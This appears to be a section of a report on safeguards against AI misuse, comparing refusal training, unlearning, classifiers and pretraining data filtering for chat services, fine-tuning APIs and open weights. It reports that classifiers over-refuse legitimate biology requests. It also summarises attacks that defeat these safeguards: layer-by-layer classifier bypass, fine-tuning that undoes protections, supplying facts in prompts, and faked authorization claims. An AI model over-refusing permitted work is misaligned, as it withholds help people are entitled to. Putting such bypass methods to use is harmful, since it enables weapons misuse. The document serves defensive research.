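### A chat service

An attacker who can only chat with a model is limited to prompt attacks, including long conversations and text computed on a similar open model. The company can watch for repeated attempts, close accounts, and screen requests and answers with separate models called classifiers.

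Refusal training is the natural base for such a service because it can cover any harm the developer can describe, including harms that involve little knowledge to unlearn. But the training has to include jailbreaks. In one comparison, SFT without them did far worse than unlearning. In another, refusal training that included them did about as well as unlearning.

Unlearning can add protection on a narrow technical subject. RMU, for example, resisted simple prompts and slowed human attackers. But adapted attacks recovered much of the knowledge it had suppressed, so a company can't safely assume that knowledge is gone.

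### When the same prompts defeat both

Suppose a developer tries one set of jailbreak prompts on two versions of a model. The refusal-trained version fails on 40% of them and the unlearned version on 50%. If a model with both safeguards gives harmful help only when both fail, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{refusal fails}) \times P(\text{unlearning fails} \mid \text{refusal fails}).$$

Suppose 40% of prompts defeat refusal and 50% defeat unlearning. If the failures are independent, 20% of prompts defeat both safeguards. If every prompt that defeats refusal also defeats unlearning, 40% defeat both, so unlearning has added nothing. If the two safeguards fail on entirely different prompts, no prompt defeats both.

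A developer who combines refusal training with unlearning should test whether the same prompts get past both, since wrongly assuming that the two fail independently could lead the developer to report half the true rate of successful attacks. To test this, the developer can count how many of the prompts that got past refusal also get past unlearning. Prompts that refusal already stops don't show the benefit of a second layer. The developer should then attack the combined model again, because training for one safeguard may weaken the other.

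These rates are also per prompt, not per attacker. Someone who tried ten prompts, each with an independent 20% chance of success, would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. If each prompt had a 40% chance, that would rise to more than 99%. At either rate, the model has little protection unless the service notices repeated attempts and stops them.

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) show that a single prompt can often get past several layers of protection. They protected Qwen3-14B, an open model, with one classifier on requests and another on answers. An attack that paraphrases requests persuasively never succeeded on their set of clearly dangerous requests. They then designed an attack that defeats the layers one at a time and combines the results in a single prompt. It succeeded 71% of the time. The attacker needed only chat access but could tell which layer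 had blocked a request. An attack prepared on a different set of safeguards, with no access to the target system, still succeeded 33% of the time.

The layers in this experiment were classifiers, so the percentages don't apply to refusal training and unlearning. But the result shows that a test with ordinary jailbreaks can make a layered defense look perfect when it isn't.

### Access for approved users

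Both safeguards hinder people with good reasons to ask. With a refusal, users at least know that the system has declined, so they can rephrase the question or apply for access. An unlearned model may give them nonsense or a wrong answer with no sign that a safeguard caused it.

Li and colleagues recognized this drawback when they proposed unlearning. Much scientific knowledge has both good and bad uses, especially in cybersecurity, where unlearning might hurt defenders as much as attackers. They suggested serving the unlearned model to everyone and the full model only to approved users, such as security professionals, virologists and people who test models for weaknesses. The company would have to check each applicant's identity and intentions, much as banks must verify their customers. Li and colleagues note that OpenAI had already given some researchers versions of GPT-4 with fewer guardrails.

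This arrangement needs two models. The company already has the second, which is the full model from before unlearning, but it has to host, update and guard both. Whenever it improves the full model, it also has to repeat the unlearning and testing for the public one.

Refusals are easier to lift for vetted users, particularly when a classifier outside the model enforces them, because the company can switch the classifier off for one account without changing the weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights, describes such a system. Fable 5.1 is open to the public and has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for people and organizations Anthropic has vetted.

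Refusals trained into the weights are harder to vary from user to user, because the model has to be told which users have permission. If that information arrives in the conversation, an attacker can fake it. In its own tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than the earlier Claude Opus 5. It is safer to store permission in an account setting that the user can't change.

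### A service that lets customers fine-tune

A customer who can fine-tune a model through the company's interface can include hazardous text in the training data, and even an honest customer can weaken a safeguard by accident. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) took a model protected by circuit breakers and fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text. The protection soon stopped working, much as fine-tuning on unrelated examples had weakened DPO, NPO and RMU. A company therefore can't assume that a safeguard still works after a customer fine-tunes the model.

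For models that customers retrain, Li and colleagues suggested applying unlearning after the customer has finished. The argument for unlearning over refusal is strongest here, because refusal training would leave in place any facts the customer had added. But this argument is largely untested, since Li and colleagues applied RMU to publicly released models, not to ones that a customer had retrained to restore hazardous knowledge.

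Unlearning can also harm honest customers. A vaccine company that fine-tunes a model on virology papers could lose much of what it paid for when the provider unlearns related material. The provider would also have to repeat the unlearning and the tests for every customer's model.

Renewed refusal training has similar running costs but is less likely to destroy the customer's work. In either case, the provider can screen the training examples and keep its classifiers outside the customer's copy so that fine-tuning can't alter them. The provider might sensibly screen the data first, then restore the refusals, and add unlearning only for customers who don't need the subject.

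### A model with downloadable weights

Anyone who can retrain a model's weights can undo both refusal training and unlearning. Someone with the weights can also edit activations, run prompt searches for as long as they like, and remove any classifier that comes with the model. The developer can't see any of this or recall copies of the weights.

*Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's summary of work by O'Brien and colleagues, much of which it hosted, argues that refusals and input filters are plausible safeguards only where users go through an interface that the developer monitors. That may be slightly too strong, since many people who download a model never alter it, and refusals still work for them. But neither safeguard is a good reason to publish a model that could give serious help with a weapon. The developer of such a model has to consider keeping the knowledge out from the start.

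### Never teaching the knowledge

A developer can filter hazardous documents out of the training data before the main training begins. In principle, this is the closest practical approach to removal, because the model never learns from those documents.

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used a language model to extract a list of 6,178 technical terms from papers close to the subjects in WMDP. Their strong filter dropped every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of documents in the first and longest stage of training and 9% in the final stage. Their weak filter was the same in the first stage, but in the final stage a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and restored some, so the filter dropped only about 5%. Even when a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in both stages, filtering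 added less than 1% to the training computation.

The models' scores come from two versions of the WMDP biology questions. One version left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The other never showed the model the options together, and instead compared the probability the model assigned to each answer's text. All scores are percentages, measured without any attack.

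| Training data | Multiple choice | Answer text only | MMLU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

The filtered models lost little general knowledge and scored at or near chance (25%) when they had to judge the answer text alone. They stayed well above chance on multiple choice, where the strongly filtered model scored 39.9% on the full set of 1,273 biology questions. This may be because they had learned general tricks for such questions. Three other models had correctly guessed the answers to 405 of them without seeing the questions.

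That figure also casts some doubt on how people interpret unlearning scores. If a model never trained on the subject can score 40% by educated guessing, an unlearned model that scores 25% to 30% has probably lost more than its knowledge of the subject. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it fits the evidence that RMU and NPO disrupt a model's ability to choose an answer.

O'Brien and colleagues tested two prompt attacks. One put 16 example questions with answers before the real question, which needs only chat access, and the other was a version of GCG. On average, the filtered models resisted GCG better than circuit breakers did. They resisted the examples better than the unfiltered model but worse than circuit breakers, and a model with both filtering and circuit breakers resisted them well. Filtering alone is therefore not clearly the best defense against prompt attacks,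 even though it comes closest to removal. The models had no chat training, so the tests don't show how a filtered chatbot would respond to a skilled human attacker.

The advantage of filtering was much clearer under fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text brought the knowledge back in models with circuit breakers, but not in the filtered models.

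Even perfect filtering can't stop a user from supplying the missing facts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the relevant abstract was placed before each question. Adding circuit breakers made the models resist even when the answer was in the prompt, but no model resisted a combination of fine-tuning and supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the text can also read it, so the model may add little. This argument is weaker for a model that searches for papers itself and can explain how to combine them.

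The same limit could help approved users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep one filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive knowledge only for trusted users. Without such a database, approved users would need a second model. This time it wouldn't already exist, so the company would have to pay for the main training twice. It would also have to choose which subjects to filter before training, when it may not know which will turn out to be dangerous.

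### Later work on filtering

Other results show that the effect of filtering depends heavily on the filter. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained at Anthropic on filtered and unfiltered data. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss elsewhere. This removed a third of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing, which was already small. The paper left open how much of the effect prompting or fine-tuning could reverse.

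Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. This lets a developer drop one dangerous sentence from an otherwise useful page. Their models, with up to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to have dangerous skills, so the researchers filtered out medical content instead and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. The largest filtered model predicted medical text as poorly as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole-document filtering, the equivalent fraction was about one thirtieth.

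In the same study, an attacker needed 13 times as much fine-tuning text to bring the token-filtered model up to the unfiltered model's medical ability as to do the same for the RMU model. The document-filtered model took only 1.5 times as much text as the RMU model. This experiment tested retraining, so it provides little evidence about prompt attacks.

Rathi and Radford then tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions on a subject filtered out of its training data. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Removing knowledge doesn't necessarily make a model refuse. Some of the filtered models gave fluent but false medical advice, so a developer who filters the data would still want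 the model to refuse.

A filter can also let hazardous documents through if it is too lenient, or remove useful ones if it is too strict. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes training a model so that the unwanted knowledge collects in a chosen part of its weights, which the developer can later erase. In tests with wrongly labeled data, this method removed the knowledge better than filtering did. It might also help developers limit the full model to approved users, because one training run could produce both a full model and a reduced one. The experiments so far are small.

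Unlearning may work better during the main training than after it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical documents and then used some of them for a step of gradient ascent after every 50 ordinary training steps. This is the crude method that ruins a finished model, but here the ordinary training could repair the damage as it went along. They counted the medical text an attacker needed to bring models with about 1 billion weights back to the level of an unfiltered one:

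| Safeguard | Fine-tuning text needed (million tokens) |
|---|---:|
| Document filtering | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent during training | 2.09 |

RMU added little to filtering, while gradient ascent during training multiplied the attacker's work by 20. The increase was only threefold in the smallest model, so the method may work better in larger models. But retraining is still far from impossible, since 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text in the model's main training. The test also used medicine as a stand-in for weapons knowledge.

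Filtering, like unlearning, also works less well against harms that don't depend on particular facts. O'Brien and colleagues note that models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to attack than models trained with it. They suspect that filtering works for precise technical knowledge but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harm.

### What developers did in 2026

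Leading developers mostly suppress dangerous knowledge and restrict who can access it. Before releasing its model Astra, OpenAI said it had trained the model to refuse harmful cybersecurity requests more reliably and added monitoring that could stop unauthorized activity. At first, OpenAI gave only a group of testers access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure.

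Anthropic also sends risky requests to a weaker model. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, classifiers check each prompt to Claude Fable 5 for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. The system can refuse a flagged request or pass it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and it tells the user when it switches models. Switching gives legitimate users something more useful than a refusal, but the classifiers flag many legitimate requests. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the range of biology questions that trigger the switch "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic reduced false alarms with Fable 5.1 but said the classifiers would still block some harmless uses out of caution.

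Data filtering is common too, but developers say little about what they filter. Rathi and Radford write that most leading laboratories use some basic form of data filtering. OpenAI's public summary of Astra's training data says the text was filtered for quality and safety. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 describes its filtering in similarly general terms. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists data filtering and safety training as the two parts of its safety work, but the filtering it describes covers duplicates, personal data and sexual content. Detection of other individual harms is planned for future models. OpenAI was more specific about an open-weight model in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the model card said OpenAI had filtered out hazardous biosecurity knowledge in particular. That fits, since filtering is more necessary when anyone can download the weights.

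Unlearning is not among the safeguards in these accounts. McKenzie and colleagues likewise wrote that, as far as the public knew, major developers had not adopted circuit breakers, perhaps because of over-refusal and difficulty implementing them. A company could be using either method without saying so. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about their training.

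Any removal of weapons knowledge at Anthropic has been far from complete. The company judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Fable 5.1, the public version, has the same weights, so it relies on safeguards around that knowledge.
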